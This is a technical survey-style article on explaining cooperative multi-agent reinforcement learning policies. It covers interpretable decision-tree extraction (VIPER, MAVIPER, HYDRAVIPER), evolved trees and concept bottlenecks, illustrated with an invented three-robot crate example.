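# Explaining multi-agent policies: interpretable models, post-hoc explanations, and the inference of roles and dependencies

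## Multi-agent policies and the three ways of explaining them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several decision-making programs, called agents, in a shared environment. The agents try out actions and receive a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts them to choose actions that lead to high reward more often. In cooperative MARL, the whole team works for one common reward. Applications of cooperative MARL include path planning, autonomous driving and voltage control (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*).

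An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell why it chose an action by reading its many numerical weights. Teams are harder to explain than single agents because the behaviour that matters, such as who leads and who fills in for whom, often arises from interactions between the networks. Researchers have taken three approaches. Some build policies that a person can read. Others leave the trained networks as they are and compute explanations of particular decisions or outcomes. Still others study the team as a whole and infer from its behaviour which roles the agents play and which agents depend on which others.

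### Three robots and a crate

An invented example illustrates the terms. Three robots, A, B and C, have to move a crate. A searches for the crate and sends a signal when it finds it. B perceives the signal but not A. C steps in when B does not come. The team earns 12 points if A and B take part, with or without C, 6 if only A and C take part, and 0 otherwise, so B and C earn nothing without A.

At each time step, every robot receives an observation from its sensors, and its policy selects an action. The joint policy is the three robots' policies taken together. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one run, for one robot or for the team. The robots share the reward, so when A and B deliver the crate, all three receive the same 12 points during training, even if C never moved.

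Suppose the robots learned this behaviour by trial and error rather than being programmed. An engineer who receives the three trained networks would have to discover that B follows a signal and that C is a reserve, because neither fact is written anywhere in the weights.

### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses for itself, and "partially observable" that no agent sees everything. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and the actions the agents now take. The model has eight elements:

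- N, the set of agents. For the crate these are A, B and C.
- S, the set of states. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, such as the position of every robot and of the crate.
- Uᵢ, the actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action u = (u₁, …, uₙ).
- P, the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, u) is the chance that state s′ follows when the team takes joint action u in state s.
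- r, the reward function. It assigns one number to the whole team.
- Ωᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive.
- O, the observation probabilities, which link states to observations. If B's receiver is faulty, O contains some chance that B misses the signal.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step it lies in the future.

Together they form the tuple ⟨N, S, {Uᵢ}, P, r, {Ωᵢ}, O, γ⟩. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, use these eight entries, while Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025), in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the set of agents separately, leaving seven. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy π = ⟨π₁, …, πₙ⟩ that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

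The two papers also differ over what a policy takes as input, and this difference matters more for explanation. Soulé and colleagues define a policy as a map from the current observation to an action. Sun and colleagues let the action depend on the agent's whole history of observations and actions, τᵢ. *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* (2023) notes that partial observability is the usual reason for including the past. B may have perceived the signal ten steps ago and still be on its way. An explanation based only on B's current observation would miss the signal and have to attribute the movement to something else.

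### Training together, acting apart

Most cooperative systems learn through centralised training with decentralised execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) traces the idea, which it calls "quite vague", to planning research from 2002, in which plans were made centrally but agents carried them out separately. During training, the learning algorithm may use information that the agents will lack afterwards, such as the other agents' policies or an estimate of the value of the team's joint action. Training typically takes place in a simulator, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history alone. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes two alternatives. Fully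 centralised training applies ordinary single-agent learning to the joint action, while fully decentralised training restricts each agent to local observations throughout.

The split makes policies harder to explain. A's true position may have helped to shape B's network during training, although B never observes A when the team is running. Part of the reason B behaves as it does can therefore lie in the training set-up and be missing from B's inputs.

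Value decomposition is a common way of learning under this arrangement. It uses Q-values, which estimate the reward likely to follow an action in given circumstances. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced VDN in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. VDN learns one Q-value per agent and adds them up: Q_tot(τ, u) = Q₁(τ₁, u₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ). Training compares only the total with the shared reward. QMIX, described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), replaces the sum with a small mixing network. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) contrasts VDN's unweighted sum with QMIX's positive weights, which ensure that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. With either method, each agent can take the action with its own highest value, and together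 these choices form the joint action that the model rates best. Sunehag and colleagues found that VDN did much better than agents learning individually from the team reward, and better than a single central learner.

B's Q-value does not necessarily measure B's worth to the team. The QMIX paper notes that each per-agent value is strictly a utility and does not by itself estimate an expected return. The crate example shows the difference. Without C, and with the robots' observations held fixed, the reward is 12 if A and B both go to the crate and 0 otherwise. No sum of one number for A and one for B can reproduce these rewards, because the values for "both" and "neither" would have to add up to the same total as those for "only A" and "only B", and 12 is not 0. If all four cases are equally common in training, the sum with the smallest squared error predicts 9 for both robots, 3 for either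 alone and −3 for neither. Robots that choose by these numbers still both go to the crate, which is the right policy, but a reader who took the numbers as measures of worth would wrongly conclude that A is worth something on its own. Monotonic mixing does not exclude the true rewards in this way, because no robot ever lowers the reward by joining.

### Why a team is harder to explain than one agent

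Multi-agent policies are hard to explain partly because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has k actions, a team of n agents has kⁿ joint actions. With five actions each, one robot has 5 options, three robots have 125 and ten robots have 9,765,625. At a single time step, a method that explains a choice by comparing it with every alternative has to make 4 comparisons for one robot and 124 for the three-robot crate team, and a run lasts many steps. In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues call interpreting several agents over time combinatorially more complex than interpreting individual, static decisions.

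Partial observation causes a different problem. B can behave differently in the same state of the world depending on whether it received the signal, so a record of states alone will make B look erratic. Even a perfect account of B's network would trace its behaviour back only to the signal, not to A, because B does not perceive A.

Coordination, then, has no single place in the system. After training, and given what each agent has observed, the probability of a joint action is a plain product:

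π(u | τ) = π₁(u₁ | τ₁) × π₂(u₂ | τ₂) × … × πₙ(uₙ | τₙ)

Each factor contains one agent's actions and one agent's history, so any dependency between agents must pass through their histories. For example, A's signal changes what B observes, and B's absence changes what C does. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) starts from the problem that cooperation and the order of tasks are hard to infer from raw trajectories, because each policy governs only local behaviour, possibly without any information about the other agents. A single run can also mislead. When B arrives as usual, C stands idle and looks unnecessary, and its function is visible only in runs where B does not arrive.

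The shared reward does little to resolve this. Sunehag and colleagues remark that as teams grow, individual learners become "even more confused", since most of the reward they see comes from other agents' actions. An engineer reading the reward log has much the same problem, because the log shows 12 whether or not C helps.

### What each family does

**Interpretable models** are policies or value functions whose structure a person can read. A designer can restrict the model's form before or during training, or train a readable policy (an extracted policy) just afterwards to imitate an opaque one. The input is either the environment and its reward or a set of decisions by the network to be imitated. The output is a model that can run the robot, such as a small decision tree or a network that passes all information through a layer of recognisable concepts. Its structure shows the rule by which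 an agent decides. For example, a tree for B might have a branch for "signal perceived, not yet at the crate" that ends in "move towards the signal".

**Post-hoc explanations** come after training and do not alter the policy. The method takes the trained policy, or at least the means to query it, and a decision or outcome to explain. It returns a score for each input, a sentence, a share of the reward for each agent, or a counterfactual, which describes what would have happened had one thing been different. The question is why this happened, and for B on a given run, the answer might be that it would have stayed where it was without the signal. The value of such an explanation depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the policy does or relies on. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) warns in particular against rationalisations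 that sound plausible but are not valid, because they can raise people's trust in an agent without reflecting how it decides.

**Inference of collective structure** explains how a team works by looking for patterns that exist only across agents. It usually uses the whole team's trajectories from many runs, sometimes with quantities from inside the networks. It sorts agents into roles or maps their dependencies, meaning relations in which one agent's behaviour or success changes with what another does. For the crate, a good explanation would describe A as the finder, B as the regular partner and C as the reserve, with B dependent on A's signal and C's behaviour dependent on B's absence.

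Roles and dependencies have been treated together before, though they could count as separate subjects. Soulé and colleagues review both under one heading, and one of the works they discuss, by Berenji and Vengerov on missions of unmanned aircraft, studies role inference and improves cooperation by modelling the dependencies between agents. Soulé and colleagues also caution that it would be misleading to assume that every trained team resembles an organisation. A method that always returns a set of roles will therefore sometimes return roles that do not exist.

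### When an explanation arises and how much it covers

Explanations of policies differ in timing and in scope, and the two distinctions are easy to confuse. On timing, *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, calls an agent intrinsically explainable if its designers restricted it to a form that people can follow, and an explanation post-hoc if a separate method produces it after training. On scope, a local explanation covers a single decision and a global one covers the agent's overall pattern of behaviour. Any combination of the two is possible. For example, B's tree is intrinsically explainable, and it gives a local explanation when read one branch at a time and a global one when read as a whole.

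These definitions come from work on single agents, where "global" can only mean one thing. With a team it has two meanings. A full account of B's policy is global with respect to B and still leaves out A and C. It therefore helps to keep three sizes of object apart:

| | One decision | One agent's whole policy | The team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | The branch of B's tree that led to a move | B's entire tree | A readable team value with a term for each pair of robots |
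| Post-hoc | The importance of the signal to one move by B | A summary of B's behaviour over many runs | Roles or dependencies inferred from recorded runs |

Role inference normally sits in the bottom right corner because it takes place after training and explains the agents as a group. Soulé's doctoral research, for example, extracts implicit roles and goals from trajectories after the agents have been trained, according to the abstract in LCIS's *PhD Defence "On the Organisation of a Multi-Agent Cyberdefense System"* (2025). A post-hoc explanation therefore need not be about a single decision.

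Some methods belong to two of the three families. The model in *Escaping Local Views* is built to be interpretable, since every agent's value passes through a layer of learned concepts, but it also yields dependency scores between agents. Sun and colleagues calculate these scores by adding up the model's interaction weights between the concepts of two agents, then normalising the results so that each agent's scores for its teammates sum to one. In a recorded battle from the game StarCraft II, an agent's dependency was at first split almost evenly between two teammates, 0.502 to 0.498. When one of the teammates went after a key target, the agent's score for that teammate rose modestly, to 0.541. Because the scores must sum to one, they cannot show that an agent depends on nobody. A weight inside a model is also weaker evidence of dependence than a change in the agent's behaviour when someone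 removes the teammate.

*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) divides earlier work into explanation during training and explanation after it. Its own method identifies important moments while the agents are still learning, but making explanation part of training does not by itself make the resulting policy readable.

### Where other authors draw the lines

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers, mostly about single agents, and reports no consensus on how to classify them. Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Milani and colleagues, who consider only techniques developed for a single agent, classify them by which part of the learning agent the explanation concerns: the features behind an action, the influence of the training process and environment,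 or long-term behaviour.

The two schemes can correctly classify the same model in different ways. Milani and colleagues place a decision tree that serves as a policy under action-level feature importance, because it shows which features led to each choice. Saulières places it under explanations of the whole policy, reasoning that the readable policy is the main product and the reason for any one action follows from it. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) applies the scheme of Milani and colleagues to large teams and finds the available methods inadequate, because feature-importance methods typically explain only single steps and policy-level methods require too much computation beyond small single-agent settings.

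A two-way split remains common in multi-agent work. Sun and colleagues, writing in September 2026, divide the field into post-hoc explanations and intrinsically interpretable policies. They list trajectory clustering, a natural tool for finding roles, under post-hoc methods, alongside scores for single inputs. This split may be detailed enough for a designer choosing between readable and opaque agents. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether C is a reserve, because it groups a method that could reveal this with many that could not.

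*From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence*, a 2025 survey of explainable cooperative MARL, instead sorts explanations by level: individual behaviour, interaction mechanisms, the emergence of team strategy, and performance of the whole system. In the crate example, these would cover B's response to the signal, the signalling link between A and B, the division of labour among the three robots, and the rewards of 12, 6 and 0. This scheme makes the collective part of the problem much more visible than the two-way split does. But it groups methods by what they explain, so methods as different as a readable value function and a clustering of recorded runs can both fall under interaction.

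Researchers disagree most about how to classify extracted policies. Sun and colleagues count readable surrogates as intrinsically interpretable, and Saulières also places them among interpretable policies. Milani and colleagues use both labels, describing an intrinsically interpretable policy that arises through post-hoc conversion. Poupart and colleagues discuss extraction among post-hoc methods, but they include models from "post hoc extraction" when discussing the limits of intrinsically interpretable models. They reserve the term "direct interpretability" for methods that explain the trained network itself, without a readable substitute.

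Whether the extracted tree shows B's actual rule depends on which policy runs the robot. If the engineer installs the tree in B, the tree is B's policy. If the original network still runs B, the tree only describes that network and may be wrong. Milani and colleagues write that the explanation is then "still the approximated model, not the original policy". They add that a policy learned by imitation is based only on the situations in its examples. If A found the crate in every recorded run, the tree was learned without any examples of what B does when no signal comes.

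Besides the labels, researchers dispute whether to build interpretable models or explain trained networks. Poupart and colleagues argue that models designed to be interpretable scale badly to many agents, often lose performance and fail to capture emergent behaviour, so researchers should work on the trained networks directly. Their paper is a position paper, and they call the research directions it outlines speculative. Sun and colleagues object that post-hoc explanations are approximate, can take a lot of computation and may be incorrect. Their concept model won more than 90% of its battles on a StarCraft II map that pits eight units against nine, which is evidence against the claim about performance, at least for teams of moderate size. But the model's concepts are unnamed, so Sun and colleagues still needed a post-hoc method to interpret them. After training, they measured how strongly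 each concept affected the reconstruction of each part of an agent's observation.

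## Decision trees that stand in for neural policies

A decision tree selects an action through a series of simple tests. Each internal node compares one input with a cutoff, the result determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end of the path contains the action. The tree for robot B might first test whether B has perceived a signal. If not, the path ends and B stays where it is. If so, a second test checks whether B has reached the crate, and B starts to push if it has or keeps moving if it hasn't.

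*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why small trees are readable: a person can work through the whole tree in their head, understand each part on its own, and verify what the tree will do. Readability depends heavily on size, because a tree of depth d can have up to 2ᵈ leaves, which is 4 at depth two, 64 at depth six and 32,768 at depth fifteen. Tracing one action through a tree of depth fifteen takes at most fifteen comparisons, but nobody can keep a full tree of that size in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to large extracted trees because a person cannot simulate the policy, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action.

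A tree's readability also depends on its inputs. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measure readability by the number of leaves but concede that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one. Because B's current observation leaves out past signals, its tree needs an extra input such as "signal perceived recently".

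### VIPER: copying a network into a tree

Growing a good tree by trial and error is difficult. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. After 200,000 practice runs it had reached a reward of 104 out of 200, although a tree with three nodes can earn the full 200. Their own method, VIPER, first trains a neural network and then copies it. The network serves as the expert, and the algorithm repeats five steps:

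1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the expert acts instead.
2. Feed each of these states to the expert and record the action it would have taken.
3. Add the labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from this pool, favouring states where a wrong action could be costly.
5. Fit a new tree to the training set with a standard tree-growing algorithm.

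After the last round, VIPER keeps whichever tree did best in validation.

The first three steps come from DAgger, an older imitation method. They help because a tree makes mistakes its expert would not, and so ends up in situations that never occur in the expert's own runs. Labelling the states the tree visits provides examples of how to recover.

The fourth step is VIPER's addition. It samples each state s in proportion to

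V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the reward the expert can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the reward to expect if action a comes first and the expert takes over afterwards. The difference is the most that a single wrong action could cost. If all actions lead to the same reward, the weight is zero and the state drops out of the training set. If one slip forfeits everything that follows, the state appears often. For experts without a Q-function, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives to each action.

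Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a proof and an example. They prove that the tree's shortfall against the expert equals the sum, over the states the tree visits, of V(s) minus the Q-value of the tree's action. The sampling weight is an upper limit on each of these losses. Their example is a corridor with a reward of T near the left end, reachable only by one downward turn, and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. A policy that always goes left misses the turn and earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly T. Selecting for agreement with the expert alone would still favor the first policy, because it differs from the expert only at the turn and the second differs almost everywhere.

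All of their experiments involve single agents. In the video game Pong, with the ball and paddle positions as inputs, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger needed one of 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but that they do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

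A readable policy can be verified and repaired, as Bastani and colleagues showed on a simplified version of Pong. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test runs, but a verification program found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one node by hand to correct this and then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not fail in this case, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault, but they had no way of knowing whether the network had others.

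### Why good trees can make a poor team

A team needs one tree per robot, so a larger team has more chances for a tree to disagree with its expert. Suppose each of three robots has a tree that agrees with its expert on 90% of steps, independently across robots and steps. All three trees agree with their experts on 0.9³ = 72.9% of steps. Over a 25-step episode, one tree has a chance of 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, of always agreeing with its expert. For all three trees, the chance is 0.9⁷⁵, or about 0.04%, which is about one episode in 2,700.

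These numbers greatly overstate the harm. Many departures do no harm, for example when B goes round an obstacle on the other side, and VIPER weights states because only some of them matter. A robot that departs once can often recover at the next step. The trees' errors may also cluster in the same unusual situations, in which case all three agree with their experts more than 72.9% of the time.

Comparing average rewards is fairer. Suppose each robot faces one decision that matters, and its tree gets that decision right 90% of the time. With the original networks, the team earns 12. If only A runs on its tree, the average is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If only B does, C's network covers for B's failures and the average is 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 = 11.4. If only C does, the team still earns 12, because B always arrives and C's errors don't affect the reward. If all three run on their trees, the average falls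 to about 10.2, since C's tree sometimes fails when B's has failed. The loss is moderate, but testing each tree among expert teammates would not have revealed it, and would have given C's tree a perfect score.

Even exact copies can fail to coordinate if the original policy relied on shared randomness. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026), which is not about trees, gives the example of a central teacher that directs two agents to choose opposite actions, sometimes (+1, −1) and sometimes (−1, +1). Two separate students can each reproduce their own half of this behaviour exactly. But because they choose independently, they sometimes pick the same action, and this happens half the time if the teacher uses its two options equally often. Giving both agents the same random signal solves the problem. Trees copied from networks that already act separately do not have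 this problem.

### IVIPER and MAVIPER

Milani and colleagues introduced two extensions of VIPER to several agents. The simpler one, IVIPER, handles one agent at a time. While it builds B's tree, the expert networks play A and C, as if they were part of the environment. It samples a joint situation x, which includes all agents' observations, in proportion to

Vᵢ(x) − min over aᵢ of Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

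where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions that the other agents' experts would take. Milani and colleagues recommend IVIPER for cases where only one agent needs a readable policy or where the agents do not have to coordinate. Otherwise, each tree learns to work with experts that will be gone once the other trees replace them.

MAVIPER builds all the trees together. In every round, the trees from the previous round act as a team, so the data include situations that arise because a teammate's tree has failed. Its sampling weight is

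E over a₋ᵢ of [ Qᵢ(x, πᵢ*(x), a₋ᵢ) − min over aᵢ of Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ]

where πᵢ* is agent i's expert and E is an average over all possible actions of the other agents. For each combination of teammates' actions, the formula compares the expert's choice with the worst choice.

Suppose A is at the crate, B is late, and the expert for C, the reserve robot, therefore steps in. To simplify, suppose each robot makes a single choice for the rest of the run, either to take part or to stay away. If B's expert would still set out for the crate, IVIPER computes C's weight with A and B both taking part. The team then earns 12 whatever C does, so the weight is zero and C's tree never learns from this situation. MAVIPER averages over all four combinations of A's and B's choices. C's choice makes a difference of 6 when A takes part and B does not, and no difference in the other three combinations. The average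 is 1.5, which keeps the situation in C's training data.

MAVIPER also grows the trees together, adding one level to each agent's tree in turn so that no tree gets far ahead. Before each new split, it uses temporary full-grown trees to predict, for every data point, whether each agent's finished tree would choose the correct action. It removes data points for which too few trees are predicted to be correct. In the experiments, it kept a point only if this number was at least N − 1 for N agents. The idea is that one agent's correct action is of little use when its teammates fail, so a small tree should use its few branches for situations the team can handle. However, the algorithm may discard an important situation because it is difficult for two agents at once.

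### The 2022 experiments

Milani and colleagues tested both methods on three simple simulated tasks. In physical deception, two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three targets without colliding. In predator-prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey. The experts were neural networks trained with MADDPG, another method of centralised training with decentralised execution. Episodes lasted 25 steps, and trees were at most 6 levels deep. Each tree-learning method ran with 10 random seeds, and evaluation used 100 episodes.

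There were two baselines. The imitation tree learns once from the experts' own runs, with no resampling. Fitted Q-iteration estimates action values with trees and uses no expert. The appendix gives raw scores for trees of depth 4 against neural opponents:

| Policy of the team | Defenders' success rate | Predators' catches per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Neural experts | 0.90 | 2.54 |
| MAVIPER | 0.76 | 1.37 |
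| IVIPER | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Imitation tree | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 0.00 | 0.14 |

MAVIPER clearly outperforms the other trees, but its predators catch prey only about half as often as neural predators do. Its prey come closer to matching neural performance. Neural predators caught them 2.78 times per episode, compared with 2.54 times for neural prey.

The results for IVIPER's defenders are evidence for the composition problem. When one defender used an IVIPER tree of depth 6 and its partner kept the neural network, the team retained at least 75% of the experts' performance. Two IVIPER trees of depth 4 together retained only 36% (0.32 against 0.90). The difference in depth may account for part of this gap, but MAVIPER retained 84% with trees of depth 4.

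The trees suggest a reason. Milani and colleagues examined which inputs the defenders' trees relied on, averaged over five training runs. With MAVIPER, the first defender's tree mostly used the position of one target, and the second defender's tree mostly used the position of the other. With IVIPER, both trees relied mainly on the real target, which leaves the decoy uncovered and makes it easier for the adversary to tell which target is real.

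Removing either of MAVIPER's two changes, the new weighting or the prediction step, made the defenders worse, especially when both defenders used trees. MAVIPER's defenders were also the hardest to exploit, since a neural adversary trained against each team gained the least against them. Measured by reward rather than success rate, however, the defending teams of IVIPER, MAVIPER and the imitation tree did about equally well at depth 6. Milani and colleagues consider reward misleading here because it depends partly on how well the adversary plays.

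### Trees evolved for a team

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out, for single agents, that a tree copied from an expert will be a poor policy if no tree can approximate the expert well. Some researchers therefore train trees without an expert. MIXRTs trains soft trees, which blend their branches, while other methods use artificial evolution.

In *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks*, Crespi, Custode and Iacca evolved a separate population of decision trees for each of twelve agents. Evolution determined the tests in each tree, and the agents learned by trial and error over 400 episodes which action to put in each leaf. The algorithm scored each tree by teaming it with trees from the other populations and taking the 70th percentile of its rewards. A tree that did very well could spread to the other populations.

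The task was Battlefield, a fight between two teams of twelve on a grid. Crespi and colleagues ran the process ten times and tested each resulting team in 100 new episodes. Seven of the teams eliminated all opponents in at least 91% of episodes, and the other three in 79%, 63% and 1%. But the opponents moved at random, and the agents received rewards only for their own hits and kills, so this is a weak test of coordination. One run took about 30 hours on a 16-core machine.

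The published example is a tree with 13 tests and 14 leaves. It moves its agent towards the top left until enemies appear below it or to its right, then turns towards them. If an enemy is directly above, the agent retreats to the right, or attacks if something blocks the way. Crespi and colleagues describe the agent as a "wing" that goes round the enemy. Their interpretation is plausible, but it draws on the whole pattern and is not contained in any single node. Training reached one leaf so rarely that its action is effectively random, although it looks like any other rule.

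In a follow-up, *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Crespi, Ferigo and colleagues (2023) compared this approach, which uses a separate population for each agent, with using one population for the whole team or one for each group of agents. Averaged over the ten runs, the teams eliminated all opponents in 81% of episodes with a population per agent, 75% with one per group and 51% with a single population, so grouping preserved most of the benefit with fewer populations. Starting the search from a hand-written tree made no statistically significant difference.

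### Faster training and formal checks

MAVIPER's joint training is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduced HYDRAVIPER, which coordinates the agents through their training data instead. It averages the experts' Q-values over the team and weights each situation by how much higher this average is for the experts' joint action than for the worst possible one. All agents on the team learn from the same resampled data, but each tree grows separately. In the crate example, a situation in which A has found the crate would get a weight of 12 for all three robots, including C. HYDRAVIPER also needs fewer practice runs because it collects more of them late in training and concentrates its validation runs on the most promising trees.

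The tests included two traffic simulations based on real roads in Cologne and Ingolstadt, with three and seven sets of traffic lights. All trees had a maximum depth of 4. Training times are in brackets:

| Task and measure | Neural experts | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 (41 min) | 144.4 (5.9 h) | 144.5 (3 min) |
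| Physical deception, reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 (34 min) | 7.7 (3.3 h) | 7.7 (20 min) |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 (9.4 h) | 25.9 (10.4 h) | 16.7 (3.8 h) |
| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 (21.0 h) | 24.3 (14.5 h) | 19.8 (3.1 h) |

HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER on the first two tasks in a fraction of the time, and in Ingolstadt it beat the neural experts. No tree method performed as well as the experts in cooperative navigation. MAVIPER had the longest average queues of the three tree methods on both roads, so growing trees jointly does not always help. The imitation tree did far worse, with an average queue of 138 in Cologne, which shows how much performance depends on collecting data from the trees' own runs and choosing the important situations.

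In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) wanted decision trees that a computer could check, so they trained trees to copy the neural policies of teams of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages. The trees matched the networks 78.2% of the time when their inputs were raw sensor readings, and 97.9% of the time when they could use any of 50 hand-designed features. If errors were independent, seven of the more accurate trees would all match their networks on about 86% of steps.

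Each tree had about 1,800 leaves at depth 15, too many for a person to follow, but a verification program could process them. It estimated a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. Simulations of the original networks differed from the verified safety results by less than 0.6 percentage points, so the trees' departures from the networks did little harm to safety in this task. The result is weaker than a proof about the networks, because the program checks drones in pairs and estimates how the neighbours behave from recorded runs. Adding up the collision probabilities of the pairs also overestimates the risk too much as the team grows. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that with ten drones the estimate could exceed 1% even if every pair is safe.

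Other recent work makes single-agent trees smaller. Ringer and Tokic started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and removed branches as long as the reward stayed acceptable. On a simulated moon landing, a tree cut to 32 leaves kept 78% of the network's reward, though results varied widely between runs. They did not test whether people understood the smaller trees better.

### Does extraction scale?

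Poupart and colleagues argue that methods such as DAgger and VIPER scale poorly when they have to copy the whole of a complex policy, and that this copying requires a lot of computation. They present no experiments to support this.

For small teams, HYDRAVIPER has weakened the objection that decision trees take too many resources to train. Larger teams remain a problem because its weighting compares all of a team's joint actions. The seven traffic lights in Ingolstadt have 1,944 joint actions. Dividing the lights into two groups of neighbours reduced this to 72 for the larger group and cut training time by 20% without hurting performance. Chen and colleagues believed that seven was the largest coordinated team in interpretable multi-agent learning. Crespi's evolved teams had twelve members, but they faced random opponents. Both teams are far smaller than the 2,510 traffic lights that, as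 Chen and colleagues note, neural policies have controlled in simulation.

Trees have trouble copying complex behaviour even when there is only one agent. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Ringer and Tokic's tree earned 5,023 points against the network's 8,898, despite having up to 1,024 leaves. Bastani and colleagues' tree came within 5% of a different network on a version of the same task, but it had 9,757 nodes. Poupart and colleagues are therefore largely right that a tree copying a complex policy tends to lose either performance or readability.

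Once an extracted tree is installed, it is the robot's policy, so the rule in use is known for certain. The tree no longer needs to match the old network closely, and it may even perform better. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree earned 23% more reward than the network it was copied from, although it briefly overloaded a power line in one scenario. Such a tree would be a poor description of the network even though it is a good replacement, which matters for methods that leave the network in control. For example, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tree as a surrogate to explain the agent's behaviour.

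Trees can also replace only part of a system. *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for carrying objects in which a tree can replace the neural network that adapts a robot to its partners. The policy makes only limited adjustments to a planned movement, and a separate controller works out the forces in the joints. This limits what the tree has to do, but it also means the tree explains only the adjustments.

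There is a good case for installing trees in small teams with meaningful inputs, provided that someone tests the trees together. Reading them together is a separate task. An engineer with the three crate robots' trees could see that A's tree sends a signal, B's tests for one, and C's tests whether B is missing, and could infer that C is a reserve. But C's tree doesn't show how often the team needs C, because that depends on how often B fails to arrive.

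## Concept layers and readable team values

When a decision tree is too limited for a task, designers can compromise by using neural networks for most of the computation and making one part readable. In some designs, the readable part is a layer of concepts inside each agent, between what it has perceived and what it does. In others, it is the training step that combines the agents' values into a team value.

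### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck splits a network into two functions. One, g, turns the input into a set of concepts, and the other, f, computes the output from those concepts alone. For an agent that learns Q-values, this gives

Q(τᵢ, uᵢ) = f(g(hᵢ))

where hᵢ is a numerical summary of the agent's history τᵢ. The idea comes from image classification. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gives the example of a model that grades arthritis from knee scans by first predicting features such as joint spacing and bone spurs. For robot B, the concepts might be "signal perceived", "distance to the crate" and "at the crate", and f would see nothing else.

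The concepts can be supervised or discovered. With supervised concepts, a designer names each concept and supplies its correct values during training, usually from the simulator. With discovered concepts, the designer sets only how many there are. The model learns whatever concepts help with the task, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one means.

In both cases, a person can edit a concept while the agent is running. If "signal perceived" is "no" although A has sent the signal, an engineer can change it to "yes", and B should then set out for the crate. An explanation added after the decision would not allow this kind of correction.

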